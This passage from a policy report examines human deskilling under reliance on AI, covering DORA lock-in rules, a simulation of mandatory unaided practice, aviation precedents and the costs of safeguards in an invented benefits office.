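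DORA's rules protect firms from provider lock-in but not from technology lock-in. A bank could meet the exit duty by showing that it can move its loan assessments from one AI model to another over a weekend, even if nobody at the bank could still assess a loan. The law mentions bringing a service back in-house, but a bank could do that by running a downloaded model on its own computers. To cover technology lock-in as well, the register would need a column for how much of each function staff could still perform without AI, and when the firm last tested this.

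### What unaided practice achieves

Limits and registers slow the growth of reliance. To be able to return to unaided work, an organisation also needs people who can still do it, and the obvious way to maintain their skills is to make them practise.

Park and colleagues also used their simulated population to test a rule that required people to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. They set the AI's capability at 0.9.

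| Tasks that the rule reserves for unaided work | Skill at the end | Gain over no rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | – |
| 10% | 0.218 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 92% |
| 30% | 0.418 | 163% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 232% |

Reserving a fifth of tasks prevents less than a quarter of the skill loss in the simulation. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and lose about 0.64 without the rule and 0.50 with it. The paper's abstract highlights this difference as a 92% gain, but the percentage is large because skill ends so low without the rule. Only reserving 40% of tasks lifts skill above 0.5, which the paper calls a resilience threshold.

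Unplanned failures had a similar effect in the simulations. Skill ended at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that perfect reliability leaves people most vulnerable in the long run. This supports scheduling practice rather than tolerating unreliable software, because an office can schedule an AI-free day for a quiet week but cannot choose the date of an outage.

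The paper estimates that the 20% rule lowers productivity by about a fifth on practice days. This seems too low for the world the paper simulates. If output is proportional to skill, people with a skill of 0.305 who give up an AI with a capability of 0.9 would lose about two thirds of their output for the day. In the invented office, a day without AI currently reduces output by 55%.

Park and colleagues cite aviation as their precedent. In safety alerts 13002 and 17007, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots do more manual flying when their workload is low. The alerts are advisory, so they are weaker than the compulsory rule in the simulation. Practice also causes unusually little disruption in a cockpit, because it doesn't delay passengers. In a benefits office, claimants wait longer while caseworkers practise.

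Research on pilots also shows that what people practise matters. In simulator studies that the paper cites, airline pilots had kept most of their physical flying skill, but 38% to 44% failed basic tasks that required them to keep track of the aircraft's situation, mental work that automation had taken over almost completely. The invented office could also be practising the wrong tasks. It already decides 2,000 of its 10,000 cases without AI, so it would satisfy a 20% rule today, even though its caseworkers have lost more than a third of their unaided speed. If those 2,000 cases are mostly simple renewals, the rule would achieve very little. A practice rule should therefore specify which kinds of case to decide without AI, as well as what share.

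### What each safeguard costs

Practice is one of several safeguards, and most of them mean giving up some help from AI. These are the costs in the invented office:

| Safeguard | Help forgone | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| All caseworkers spend one day in five without AI | 1,100 cases a month now, or 600 if they regain their old speed | Some skill in everyone, including those who check the AI |
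| 26 caseworkers always work without AI | 780 cases a month once they regain their old speed | Urgent claims during an outage, and people who can teach |
| 20 caseworkers go without AI for one month a year | 1,100 cases a year | Knowledge of how large the loss would be |
| A second AI supplier on standby | Almost none, but the office pays fees and must maintain its agents on both systems | Work that would stop if one supplier failed |

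Using a second supplier gives up the least help from AI, but it does nothing to maintain people's skill at working without AI. Drills also give up little help, but one month a year for a fifth of the staff is too little to maintain that skill, so drills are mainly useful for measuring it.

Retaining 26 specialists concentrates the practice in a few people. They could cover the urgent claims in an outage once they had regained their old speed, but until then the office would process about 1,100 fewer cases a month. The other 74 caseworkers would get no extra practice and would keep approving proposals they may be unable to judge.

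If the office counts only the cases it decides, neither specialists nor practice days are worthwhile as protection against an outage. The specialists would decide 650 more cases in a month-long outage than they could now, but the office would decide 780 fewer in every ordinary month. Even if practice days fully restored everyone's old speed, they would reduce output by 7,200 cases a year and save 2,500 in a month without AI. The office would need almost three such months every year to make up the loss.

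Whether regular practice is worthwhile depends on things that a count of cases leaves out, such as the urgency of some claims, the training of newcomers and the checking of the AI's work. Suppose the AI gets 80 of its 8,000 monthly proposals wrong (1%) and caseworkers miss 60% of these errors. If regular practice reduced the share they miss to 10%, they would catch 40 more errors a month. No study has yet shown an improvement of that size, so the office would have to test for it with planted errors. If the office did find such an improvement, it would be delaying 600 decisions a month to prevent 40 wrong ones. Hiring seven more caseworkers would remove the delay, and the ministry could then consider whether 40 fewer wrong decisions a month are worth seven salaries.
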